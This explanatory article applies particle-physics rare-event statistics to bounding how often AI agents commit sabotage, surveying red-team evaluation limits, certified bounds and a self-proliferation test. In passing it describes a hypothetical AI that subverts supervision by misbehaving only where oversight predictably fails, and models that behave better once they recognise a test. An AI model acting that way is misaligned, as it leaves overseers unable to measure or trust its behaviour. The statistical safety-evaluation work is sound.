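# Rare-event statistics from physics and the rate of dangerous behavior in AI models

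## What is being measured, and why can ordinary testing miss it?

Rare-event statistics deals with events so rare that an observer may watch for years and count none. Particle physicists depend on it because nobody has ever recorded some of the processes they most want to find, though theory allows them. Such a search usually ends in an upper bound on how often the process happens, if it happens at all.

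AI developers now want bounds of the same kind. Many of them offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as agents that carry out whole tasks on a computer with little supervision. An agent that works properly almost every time may still, very rarely, do serious damage, and whoever releases it needs some idea of how often that will happen.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model commits fewer than one serious act of sabotage per million agent tasks. Customers give the model ten million tasks a day, but the developer tested it on only 100,000 before release, the equivalent of about fourteen minutes of ordinary use. At the upper limit of the claimed rate, the model would commit an average of ten acts of sabotage a day in use, but only 0.1 in the whole test. These figures are invented, but the mismatch is realistic. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*,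 a research summary from the company that makes the Claude models, contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with use that might reach billions of queries a day.

### What a rate refers to

A rate is the probability that the dangerous behavior occurs in one defined unit of use. It has no meaning until the developer has specified four things.

A measured rate depends first on its unit. If a typical task takes fifty replies, one act per million tasks is one per fifty million replies, so a developer could make the same model look fifty times safer by changing the denominator. The behavior also needs a definition precise enough to settle, for example, whether "serious sabotage" includes deleting a log file that someone restores within the hour. The rate also depends on the input distribution, meaning which tasks the model receives and how often it receives each kind. Anthropic gives the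 example of a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get a model past its safeguards) that looks useless after thousands of attempts in an evaluation but works after perhaps a million in the real world. Finally, a person, program or model has to judge whether each output counts. A judge that overlooks half of all sabotage will halve the measured rate, even if the model hasn't changed.

*Probabilistic Methods*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), quotes Wu and Hilton's (2025) definition of the problem. The task is to estimate the probability of a "binary property" of a model's output, given a "formally specified" input distribution, when that probability is "too small to estimate by random sampling". Sabotage comes in degrees, so the judge has to set a yes-or-no threshold to make it binary. Nobody can formally specify what customers will ask for next year, so applying a rate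 measured on test tasks to real use requires a further assumption.

### From a rate to a count, and back

Suppose the developer has settled all four, and the true rate is $p$. If the tasks are independent of one another, the number $k$ of sabotaged tasks among $N$ follows the binomial distribution, the same law that governs the number of sixes in $N$ throws of a die:

$$P(k)=\binom{N}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{N-k}$$

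When $N$ is large and $p$ tiny, only their product matters. Call it $\mu=Np$, the expected count. The binomial then turns into the simpler Poisson distribution:

$$P(k)=\frac{\mu^{k}e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

A test with a fixed number of tasks strictly calls for the binomial formula, but at the rates in the example the two formulas agree to several decimal places.

With $\mu=0.1$, the chance that the test shows no sabotage is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. For a model ten times worse, with ten acts per million tasks or a hundred a day in use, the expected count in the test is 1, and the test still comes out clean 37% of the time. A clean result becomes very unlikely (about 1 chance in 22,000) only at around one act in ten thousand tasks, or a thousand a day. The developer can therefore use this test to catch a model a hundred times worse than the claim, but can't rely on it to catch one ten times worse.

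The remedy in physics is more exposure, the amount of observation in which the event could have appeared. For a detector that means atoms times years; for a model it means the number of test units. Exposure enters alongside the detection efficiency $\varepsilon$, the probability that a real event gets recorded as one:

$$\mu=p\,\varepsilon\,N$$

*Statistics* (Cowan and Lista, 2025), a chapter in the Particle Data Group's standard reference for particle physics, gives the same product for collider experiments, with a reaction's cross section in place of $p$.

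An experimenter knows the count and wants the rate, so the reasoning has to run backward. The upper limit is the largest rate still compatible with the data:

$$p_{\text{up}}=\frac{\mu_{\text{up}}}{\varepsilon N}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{up}}$ depends only on the count and the risk of error the experimenter accepts, as long as nothing harmless can be mistaken for an event. Cowan and Lista tabulate its values, which at 90% confidence are 2.30 for zero events, 3.89 for one and 5.32 for two. With a perfect judge, a test of 100,000 tasks that finds no events gives an upper limit of 23 acts per million tasks, which is far too high to support the claim.

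The "90%" is the confidence level, and it describes the procedure. If many teams repeated the experiment and each calculated a limit in the same way, at least 90% of their limits would lie at or above the true rate, whatever that rate is:

$$P(p_{\text{up}}\ge p)\ge 0.90$$

In this formula, $p_{\text{up}}$ is random and changes from one experiment to the next, while $p$ is fixed. Cowan and Lista stress that in this framework the probability has no meaning for a single interval once it has been calculated. A reader who takes a 90% limit to mean "there is a 90% chance that the rate is below this" is using the Bayesian framework, where probability measures belief and the answer depends on prior beliefs.

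None of this arithmetic covers systematic uncertainty, the error that more data of the same kind does not reduce. If $s$ stands for its size, the typical error in an estimated rate is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}+s^{2}}$$

Running a hundred times as many tasks divides the first term by a hundred but does not change $s$. Suppose the test tasks provoke sabotage half as often as real tasks do, perhaps because they are shorter or because the model recognizes them as a test. The developer will then underestimate the rate by half, and running more of the same tasks will only make the wrong estimate more precise.

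### Proton decay as the model case

Every atomic nucleus contains protons, and no one has ever observed a proton decay. Grand unified theories, which trace three of the fundamental forces to a single one, predict that protons eventually do decay. Many of these theories favor a decay into a positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart, and a neutral pion, a short-lived particle that normally turns into two gamma rays. The predicted lifetimes are more than 10²⁰ times the age of the universe. Nobody can watch one proton for that long, so physicists watch an enormous number of protons for a few years.

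Super-Kamiokande is a tank of 50,000 tons of very pure water under about 1,000 meters of rock in Gifu Prefecture, Japan. More than 11,000 light sensors face the water and record the faint rings of light that fast charged particles produce in it. Analysts normally use the inner 22,500 tons, which hold about $7.5\times10^{33}$ protons, according to the Super-Kamiokande Collaboration's *Search for proton decay via $p \to e^{+}\pi^{0}\pi^{0}$* (2026).

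Takenaka, Abe and colleagues (2020), in *Search for proton decay via $p\to e^+\pi^0$*, analyzed data from April 1996 to May 2018, with an exposure of 450 kiloton-years, or about $1.5\times10^{35}$ proton-years. Some of that exposure came from water within two meters of the wall, which earlier analyses had excluded because passing cosmic-ray particles and faulty sensor discharges there can mimic real events. Takenaka and colleagues tightened their filters, checked the contamination by eye and included water up to one meter from the wall, where contamination stayed below 1%. They went no closer because contamination reached 2% in the next half-meter.

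An event counted as a possible proton decay only if it met several conditions. It had to show two or three rings, all of the fuzzy-edged kind that electrons and gamma rays make, and no delayed electron of the sort a decaying muon leaves behind. In three-ring events, two of the rings also had to fit a pion. The total mass had to be near a proton's, and the total momentum had to be low, since a proton at rest has no momentum to pass on. Neutrinos from the atmosphere cause most of the background, the events that look like proton decay but are not. They often knock neutrons loose, which proton decays rarely do, so in the most recent data a detected neutron ruled the event out.

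To find the detection efficiency, the team applied the same criteria to simulated proton decays. About 40% passed in the usual volume and 26% in the added water, or roughly 37% overall. Many real decays would fail because the oxygen nucleus around the proton can absorb or deflect the pion. The team also simulated 2,000 years' worth of neutrinos, which gave an expected background of 0.59 events. The real data contained no candidates.

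That is enough to reconstruct the result. The upper limit on the decay rate is 2.30 divided by the efficiency times the exposure, and the lower limit on the lifetime is the inverse:

$$\frac{0.37\times1.5\times10^{35}}{2.30}\approx2.4\times10^{34}\ \text{years}$$

Takenaka and colleagues published exactly this figure, at 90% confidence, and as of April 2026 the collaboration still referred to theirs as the latest analysis of this decay. Their calculation was a more elaborate Bayesian one that split the data into eight regions and allowed for errors in the efficiency, the exposure and the background. The short version gives the same figure because the background drops out of their formula when the count is zero and the systematic uncertainties were modest. The uncertainty in the efficiency was 9% in one range of momentum and 16% in the other. It came mostly from imperfect knowledge of how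 protons and pions behave inside a nucleus, which more years of observing the water would not improve.

While the count stays at zero, the lower limit on the proton's lifetime grows almost in proportion to the exposure. *Search for Proton Decay via p -> e+ pi0*, by Shiozawa, Viren and colleagues, used 25.5 kiloton-years of exposure, little more than one year of observation with the detector's usual volume, and excluded lifetimes below $1.6\times10^{33}$ years. The collaboration's *Search for Proton Decay via $p \to e^+\pi^0$* (2016) used twelve times the exposure and raised the limit tenfold.

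A strong limit takes more than a large exposure. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) covers decays into a positron and an unknown invisible particle, using 401 kiloton-years of data from the same detector. The only signature is a single ring. In the longest stretch of data, the efficiency is above 95%, but in that stretch alone the team expected about 5,800 neutrino events that look the same, and observed about 6,000 events. The resulting limit, $1.72\times10^{33}$ years, is about fourteen times weaker than the one from the pion search, which misses most real decays but has almost no false positives. Anyone designing a judge for AI outputs faces the same trade-off between missed cases and false positives.

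A limit also applies to only one kind of decay, just as a bound on how often a model commits sabotage does not limit how often it gives dangerous advice. But a null result can still rule out a theory. Super-Kamiokande and earlier experiments have ruled out the predictions of the simplest grand unified theories without confirming any proton decays.

The terms carry over to AI evaluation as follows.

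| Physics term | In the proton search | In the sabotage example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A proton decays into a positron and a neutral pion | The model commits serious sabotage during a task |
| Exposure | $1.5\times10^{35}$ proton-years | 100,000 test tasks |
| Signature | Number and type of rings, mass, momentum | The definition of serious sabotage that the judge applies |
| Detection efficiency | Share of simulated decays that pass, about 37% | The judge's recall: the share of real sabotage that it flags |
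| Background | Neutrino events that pass, 0.59 expected | The judge's false alarms |
| Upper limit | One decay per $2.4\times10^{34}$ proton-years | The largest sabotage rate compatible with the test |
| Systematic uncertainty | Imperfect models of the nucleus | Test tasks unlike real ones, errors in the judge's assumed recall |

### Why a rare failure can matter as much as a common one

A failure in one task per million can still be a serious problem if each failure does enough harm. Suppose the same agent garbles the formatting in one task out of a hundred. That is 100,000 slips a day, each wasting a minute of somebody's time. Ten acts of sabotage a day would do as much damage if each wasted about a month of somebody's work, and sabotage of a company's systems could easily do more. Developers also find the common failures in testing and can fix them before release, so the failures that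 remain in a released model are disproportionately rare ones.

If a single failure could be catastrophic, a possibility Anthropic raises, the useful number is the chance of at least one failure rather than the average harm. That chance is $1-e^{-\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the expected number of failures. At a rate of exactly one dangerous act per million tasks, with ten million tasks a day, it exceeds 99.99% on the first day.

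A cheaper alternative to very large-scale testing is to release the model and monitor its use. One day of use provides a hundred times the exposure of the test, so a developer who monitored it well would soon have a decent estimate of the rate. This may well be the better plan for harm that people can notice and undo, but it doesn't protect against a catastrophe on the first day, and it assumes that somebody notices the harm.

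AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside research, lists low-probability estimation among the problems it wants people to work on. It argues that an AI system intent on subverting human supervision might choose to act harmfully only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably fail. AISI doesn't estimate how likely such a system is. But a test of 100,000 tasks could miss failures at the same rate just as easily whether they were deliberate or accidental.

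AISI asks in particular for better methods for the benchmarks that Wu and Hilton published with their definition, and for progress on what Irving and colleagues (2025) call "eliciting bad contexts". This means finding out whether a model contains enough information for researchers to construct the situations in which it would misbehave, without waiting for one to turn up in a random sample.

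## What does it prove to have seen no dangerous behavior at all?

A clean test puts an upper limit on the rate, and the limit takes one line of algebra. If each task goes wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $n$ tasks go well with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p_{\text{up}})^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\text{up}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

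Statisticians call this the rule of three. The proton-decay searches used 90% confidence, which replaces the 3 with 2.30, so setting the same upper limit at 95% confidence takes about 30% more exposure.

For the developer's 100,000 clean tasks, the limit rises from 23 to 30 acts of sabotage per million tasks, which is thirty times the rate the developer wants to claim. Lowering the limit to one per million would take about three million clean, independent tasks. Customers send that many in about seven hours, but a developer has to build the test tasks and pay for the computing.

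A model that only just meets the target, at one dangerous act per million tasks, has a 5% chance of passing this larger test, which requires three million tasks with no dangerous acts. A model with half that rate passes 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. To be likely to pass, a model must therefore be a good deal safer than the developer hopes to claim.

Drug researchers have used the rule of three for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that regulators want companies to use it even for side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale. If nobody in a trial of 300 people has a particular side effect, its estimated frequency is up to 1%, however rare it really is. For any report of zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse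 effects* suggests asking how many patients the researchers followed and for how long, and also how thoroughly they looked, which the rule of three does not take into account.

### When the test finds one or two failures

Clopper and Pearson published the exact limit for any number of failures in 1934. For $x$ failures, the 95% upper limit is the rate at which $x$ or fewer would turn up only 5% of the time:

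$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_{\text{up}}^{k}(1-p_{\text{up}})^{n-k}=0.05$$

With $x=0$ this reduces to the rule of three. For one failure the equation becomes $(1-p)^n+np(1-p)^{n-1}=0.05$, which gives $p \approx 4.74/n$ when $n$ is large. For two failures the limit is about $6.30/n$. In the developer's 100,000 tasks, one act of sabotage would raise the limit from 30 per million to 47, and two would raise it to 63.

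A developer can use the same numbers to plan a test that allows a few failures, as long as it fixes the number of tasks beforehand. With 6.3 million tasks, it can see up to two acts of sabotage and still claim a rate of at most one per million. The extra tasks mainly make a good model less likely to fail by chance. A model at a tenth of the target rate passes this test 97% of the time, compared with 74% for the three-million-task test that allows no failures.

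Many publications give two-sided intervals, which split the 5% between a lower and an upper limit. The numerator for zero failures then rises from 3.00 to 3.69. With zero failures in 50 trials, the upper limit is 5.8% by the one-sided formula and 7.1% by the two-sided one. A reader comparing two limits therefore needs to know whether each is one-sided or two-sided.

### How much the answer depends on the prior

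A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution $f(p)$, which expresses how plausible each rate seemed before the test, and multiplies it by the probability of the data:

$$f(p\mid\text{no failures})\propto(1-p)^n f(p)$$

The probability of a clean test, $(1-p)^n$, is nearly the same for all rates far below $1/n$. With 100,000 tasks, that probability is 90% if the true rate is one per million and 99.99% if it is one per billion. A clean test therefore does little to distinguish those two rates, and the analyst's initial opinion about them hardly changes.

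Applying three priors to the same 100,000 clean tasks shows how much the choice of prior matters. The uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. The log-uniform prior used here gives equal weight to each tenfold range between $10^{-12}$ and 1.

| Prior | Chance that the rate is below one per million, before the test | The same chance after the test | 95% upper limit, per million tasks |
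|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0001% | 10% | 30 |
| Jeffreys | 0.06% | 35% | 19 |
| Log-uniform | 50% | 88% | 3.6 |

The 88% is weaker support for the developer's claim than it looks, because 50 points of it came from the prior, before anyone ran a task. Extending the log-uniform prior to even smaller rates would push the limit toward zero with no further testing. The uniform prior starts with odds of a million to one against the claim, so it isn't neutral either, even though it gives the same limit as the rule of three. None of these priors is obviously wrong for a new model. When testing has found no failures, a Bayesian limit is worth little unless the analyst also publishes the prior and shows the limits that other priors would give.

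### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, leaves the prior to the reader and calculates how far a clean result should shift it. (Red teams attack a system in order to find its weaknesses.) The calculation compares an elevated harm rate $p_u$ with an acceptable one $p_s=rp_u$, where $r$ is usually one half. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean test at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

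$$\Lambda_0=\left[\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right]^n\approx e^{-np_u(1-r)}$$

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by $\Lambda_0$ gives the new odds. If $\Lambda_0$ is near 1, the test result barely changes the odds.

Kaur's evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which a single result can change these odds within a fixed testing budget. For evidence of safety, that result is seeing no dangerous behavior in the whole budget. AdvBench, for example, is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If the two rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on all 520 cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

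Kaur turns the formula around to get the number of clean prompts that each standard of evidence requires:

| Standard | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the elevated rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at the elevated rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
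| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row is the rule of three again. The others depend on the comparison with half the rate.

The right row depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is $L$ times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds that the model is unsafe are $O_0$, the developer should release only when $\Lambda_0$ is at most $1/(LO_0)$. A regulator who sets $L$ at 100 and starts from even odds therefore needs the hundredfold reduction, which takes about 9.2 million clean tasks if the elevated rate is one per million.

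A budget of $N_{\max}$ tests also implies a boundary, below which even a clean sheet cannot shift the odds by the required factor $\tau$:

$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}$$

With 100,000 trials and the weakest standard in the table, halving the odds, the boundary is about $1.4\times10^{-5}$, or 14 per million. Kaur does not claim to know which harms have rates below it, since nobody has good measurements for the most catastrophic categories. Kaur argues that for any that do, developers should stop building bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The limit of 100,000 trials is an assumption about cost, and a developer that could afford three million would lower the boundary to about 0.46 per million.

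Kaur's most surprising result concerns the relative weight of a clean sheet and a single failure. The two carry equal evidence at a crossing rate of

$$p^{\times}\approx\frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}$$

which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and about 7 per million for 100,000. Above the crossing rate, Kaur finds, the clean sheet is the stronger evidence. At an elevated rate of 1%, it carries 1.4 times as much as one observed failure.

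That comparison is easy to misread because a single failure can also be evidence of safety. A test of 520 prompts should produce about five failures at a rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, so seeing only one favors the lower rate. Seeing none is, unsurprisingly, stronger evidence for it. It is only between the crossing rate and twice that rate that a single failure points the other way and zero failures still outweigh it.

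Kaur also separates how often a model causes harm from whether it can cause harm at all. One reproducible failure nearly settles whether it can, but seeing no failures in any feasible number of tests is almost no evidence that it can't.

### Better tests or bigger ones

The boundary of 14 per million comes from comparing an elevated rate with an acceptable rate half as high. Lowering the acceptable rate, even to zero, would at most halve the boundary, to 7 per million. Raising it closer to the elevated rate has a much larger effect. With an acceptable rate at 90% of the elevated one, the boundary would be 69 per million.

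The choice of elevated rate matters far more. Suppose the developer considers one dangerous act per million tasks acceptable. Relative to that rate, its 100,000 clean tasks cut the odds of a rate of ten per million by a factor of 2.5, and the odds of a hundred per million by a factor of about 20,000. How informative the test is therefore depends on which elevated rate the developer wants to rule out.

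Kaur's own way around the boundary is a more discriminating test. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a red-team campaign gets harmful output from an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the probability that it gets some from an acceptable one. A campaign that finds nothing then has a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

If the attackers succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. An ordinary benchmark comparing dangerous behavior rates of 0.1% and 0.05% needs about 4,400 prompts with no dangerous behavior to do the same. But if the attackers also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, one failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third, and five together cut them by less than ninefold. The attack success rate against unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so that figure alone isn't enough to calculate how much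 a failed campaign lowers the odds.

These percentages are illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. Measuring $q_1$ takes a reference model that researchers know to be dangerous, and measuring $q_0$ takes one they know to be acceptable. If the model under test recognizes the evaluation and behaves better as a result, the measured $q_1$ is too high. The unit also changes from the prompt to the campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last answer, has run one trial. A failed campaign is evidence about which kind of model the attackers faced, but it doesn't by itself give a rate of dangerous behavior per task in ordinary use.

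### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied the formulas to eight published suites. Seven contain the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% harm rate at the 5% standard, but none contains the 2,995 needed to rule out a rate of 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would get through StrongREJECT's 313 prompts without a harmful output 73% of the time, and through AdvBench 59% of the time. If a model produces no harmful output on AdvBench, the upper limit on its harm rate is one in 174. For the largest suite, with 2,100 questions, the limit is one in 701.

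Comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than setting a bound on one model's rate. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate. The eight suites have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting that change.

The number of prompts is the only measured input in these calculations. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and some of the suites don't test for harmful output. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. The audit is best read as showing what tests of these sizes could prove if they were otherwise ideal.

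Benchmarks often contain many variants of the same request, and a model's answers to them tend to agree. If the prompts come in families of 25 and the answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. Kaur also compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

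Developers could help by publishing their counts. In nine public disclosures from AI companies, Kaur found only one binary harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal, which gives a two-sided interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per response.

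### What certified bounds cover

Several groups now publish certified bounds on the probability that a language model produces harmful output. Each bound holds over a distribution the researchers chose, and these distributions have little in common.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a single fixed prompt produces the behavior when the model's answer is sampled at random, which may be called the prompt's elicitation probability. A benchmark can miss the behavior even when this probability is substantial, because most benchmarks sample each prompt only a few times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) sampled the same prompts repeatedly and found that models with similar scores on tests with few samples per prompt could fail at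 quite different rates.

When random sampling turns up no harmful answers, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit is zero. Nazeri and colleagues get a positive lower bound by calculating probabilities directly. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its possible answers form a tree, and the probability of each answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Their algorithm searches for harmful branches, guided by differences in the model's internal activity between harmful and harmless answers, and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. If the search misses some, the total will be too low, but it can't exceed the true probability of a harmful answer.

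In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive. They judged the answers with a word list that flagged three chemicals. Random sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for roughly 70 to 95 short answers, found nothing harmful and gave upper limits of 4% to 5%. With the same budget, the search proved that the probability of a flagged answer was at least 6 in 10 million at one setting. The model can therefore produce flagged output, but the upper and lower limits on its probability are almost five orders of magnitude apart.

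*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lower bound of this kind can show that a model is unsafe "but never that it is safe". Its method bounds the probability from both sides. It explores the most likely unfinished answers first and tracks how much probability is still unresolved, which is the gap between the two bounds. For one small Qwen model on prompts that invite toxic replies, with answers of at most 32 tokens, the average bounds put the probability of an acceptable answer between 68% and 91%. The search ignores branches with a probability below one in a thousand, so it is far from ruling out failures at one per million. *BEAVER* also calls a prompt safe if at least 90% of its possible answers, by probability, are acceptable, so a "safe" prompt may fail one time in ten.

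They then moved from single prompts to a population of prompts. For each task, they drew 300 prompts at random from a pool of ordinary test requests combined with adversarial instructions, and used Clopper–Pearson to bound the share of the pool that was risky. A prompt counts as risky if more than 10% of a model's answers to it are unacceptable. In the privacy task, at least 42% of the pool was risky for each of the five models, with 95% confidence. The guarantee covers short, raw answers to prompts from that pool, generated at a standard randomness setting.

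Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, certify whole conversations. For each harmful goal, such as making a toxin, they had language models write 100 milder, related questions, then linked those with similar meanings into a network. They generated conversations by random walks and other random rules on this network, including one that moves toward the goal when the tested model answers and backs off when it refuses. They ran 50 conversations for each combination of goal and rule, had GPT-4o judge them, and calculated two-sided 95% intervals.

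For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime goals, the median interval under one rule ran from 72% to 94%. For Amazon's Nova Premier, it ran from 0 to 7.1% under the same rule, the interval for zero catastrophic conversations in 50. These intervals are tight enough to rank the two models, but they describe simulated attackers with a fixed supply of questions. They don't measure how often real users hold such conversations, and an upper limit of 7.1% would be alarming if it applied to ordinary use.

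### From one attempt to many

An agent that fails at a dangerous task can often try again, so a limit on its chance of success in one attempt isn't enough. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a clean record proves about a whole series of attempts, and finds that the answer depends heavily on how much the agent loses when it fails.

In a 2024 evaluation, Phuong and colleagues split a self-proliferation task (one that could help an agent spread or sustain itself) into four milestones. They started the agent ten times from a prepared state before each milestone, and it failed all 40 times. Using uniform priors, they reported a Bayesian bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the probability of completing the task in a single run.

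Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the same record to calculate how many attempts the agent can make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt here is one try at one milestone. If all four milestones are equally hard, the 40 failures are consistent with a success probability of up to 8.8% at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it has to pass all four in a row, which has a probability of at most about $0.088^4$, or 6 in 100,000. A simple bound then keeps the chance of finishing within 1% for 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent instead keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and the chance stays within 1% for just 10 attempts.

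Both figures assume that the agent's chance of reaching a milestone is never higher in real use than it was from the prepared state, whatever the agent has learned along the way. The test doesn't check this assumption, and there is some reason to doubt it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues, who found that milestone-based estimates can be lower than the success rates of agents that attempt the whole task.

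## How is a limit set when the detector raises false alarms and misses events?

The limits on the developer's model so far assumed a perfect judge. A real judge flags some harmless outputs and overlooks some dangerous ones. Suppose this one catches 60% of real sabotage, and that in 100,000 tasks without any sabotage it would still raise three false alarms on average. The number of flags $n$ then follows a Poisson distribution whose mean has two parts:

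$$P(n\mid\mu)=\frac{(\mu+b)^{n}e^{-(\mu+b)}}{n!}$$

The background $b$ is 3, and $\mu$ is the expected number of flags from real sabotage. The efficiency times the number of tasks is 60,000. Dividing $\mu$ by this product gives the rate of sabotage, so each expected flag from real sabotage corresponds to about 17 acts per million tasks.

### Why subtracting the background isn't enough

The obvious procedure, finding an upper limit on the total, $\mu+b$, and subtracting the background, can give a negative limit. For three flags, the 90% limit on the total is 6.68. Subtracting the background of 3 leaves 3.68 for real sabotage, or 61 acts per million tasks. For zero flags, the limit on the total is 2.30, and the same subtraction leaves −0.70, which excludes every possible rate, including zero. Yet zero flags isn't a very strange result, since the test has a 5% chance of producing none if the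 model never commits sabotage.

The procedure still has its stated coverage, since a 90% interval may miss the true value in one experiment out of ten. Feldman and Cousins, in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, point out that a physicist could preserve the coverage by publishing the empty interval, but would knowingly be publishing a wrong result. The physicist may be tempted to change the confidence level instead. Cowan (2025) gives students the example of zero observed events with 2.5 expected from background. The 90% limit is negative, the 95% limit is 0.496, and a level of 91.7923% gives a limit of 0.0001. If there is no signal, the average 95% limit from such an experiment is 4.44, so all of these limits reflect luck more than the quality of the detector.

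Feldman and Cousins also found a problem with letting the result decide whether to publish an upper limit or a two-sided interval, a practice they call flip-flopping. Suppose a physicist measures a quantity that can't be negative, with a normally distributed error of size $\sigma$. If the result is below $3\sigma$, she publishes an upper limit, and otherwise a two-sided interval, both from standard 90% tables. If the true value is $2\sigma$, her upper limit falls below it in 10% of experiments, when the measurement is more than $1.28\sigma$ too low. Her two-sided interval lies entirely above it in another 5%, when the measurement is more than $1.64\sigma$ too high. The interval she publishes therefore contains the true value only 85% of the time, even though both tables are correct. A developer does the same thing by reporting "fewer than so many per million" after a quiet test but an estimated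 rate after a worrying one.

### The Feldman–Cousins construction

Their solution builds on a method that Jerzy Neyman published in 1937. For each possible value of $\mu$, the experimenter chooses a set of counts that together have at least a 90% probability if that value is true. On a graph with counts along the bottom and $\mu$ up the side, these sets are horizontal bars, and together they form a confidence belt. After the experiment, the experimenter draws a vertical line at the observed count. The confidence interval consists of every $\mu$ whose bar the line crosses. Whatever the true $\mu$ is, the count lands in its bar at least 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the interval contains the true value.

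Neyman's method leaves the analyst free to choose which counts go into each bar, provided the choice doesn't depend on the data. An ordinary upper limit comes from leaving out the lowest counts. Feldman and Cousins rank the counts by a likelihood ratio instead:

$$R=\frac{P(n\mid\mu)}{P(n\mid\mu_{\text{best}})},\qquad \mu_{\text{best}}=\max(0,\,n-b)$$

The denominator is the highest probability that any permitted value of $\mu$ gives to that count. The analyst adds counts to the bar in descending order of $R$ until their total probability reaches 90%. Feldman and Cousins work through the case of $\mu=0.5$ with a background of 3, which for the developer means a sabotage rate of about 8 per million:

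| Order of entry | Flags | Probability if $\mu=0.5$ | Probability if $\mu=\mu_{\text{best}}$ | $R$ | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 18.9% | 19.5% | 0.97 | 19% |
| Second | 3 | 21.6% | 22.4% | 0.96 | 40% |
| Third | 2 | 18.5% | 22.4% | 0.83 | 59% |
| Fourth | 5 | 13.2% | 17.5% | 0.75 | 72% |
| Fifth | 1 | 10.6% | 14.9% | 0.71 | 83% |
| Sixth | 0 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 0.61 | 86% |
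| Seventh | 6 | 7.7% | 16.1% | 0.48 | 93% |
| Left out | 7 | 3.9% | 14.9% | 0.26 | – |

Adding a count of six brings the total probability above 90%, so the bar for $\mu=0.5$ runs from zero to six flags. Zero flags is included even though its probability is only 3%, because no permitted value of $\mu$ could raise that probability above 5%. An ordinary upper limit would leave zero out for every $\mu$, so observing zero flags would exclude every rate.

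Feldman and Cousins repeated this by computer for values of $\mu$ from 0 to 50 in steps of 0.005 and published the results as tables. With a background of 3, the 90% interval starts at zero for any count up to five, so it is in effect an upper limit. At six flags the lower end rises to 0.15 and the interval becomes two-sided. The count alone determines which kind of interval is reported, so the analyst cannot flip-flop between them.

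Dividing the published intervals by 60,000 gives the developer's results:

| Flags | 90% interval for $\mu$ | Acts of sabotage per million tasks, 90% | The same, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1.08 | 0 to 18 | 0 to 27 |
| 3 | 0 to 4.42 | 0 to 74 | 0 to 88 |
| 8 | 1.51 to 10.99 | 25 to 183 | 16 to 205 |

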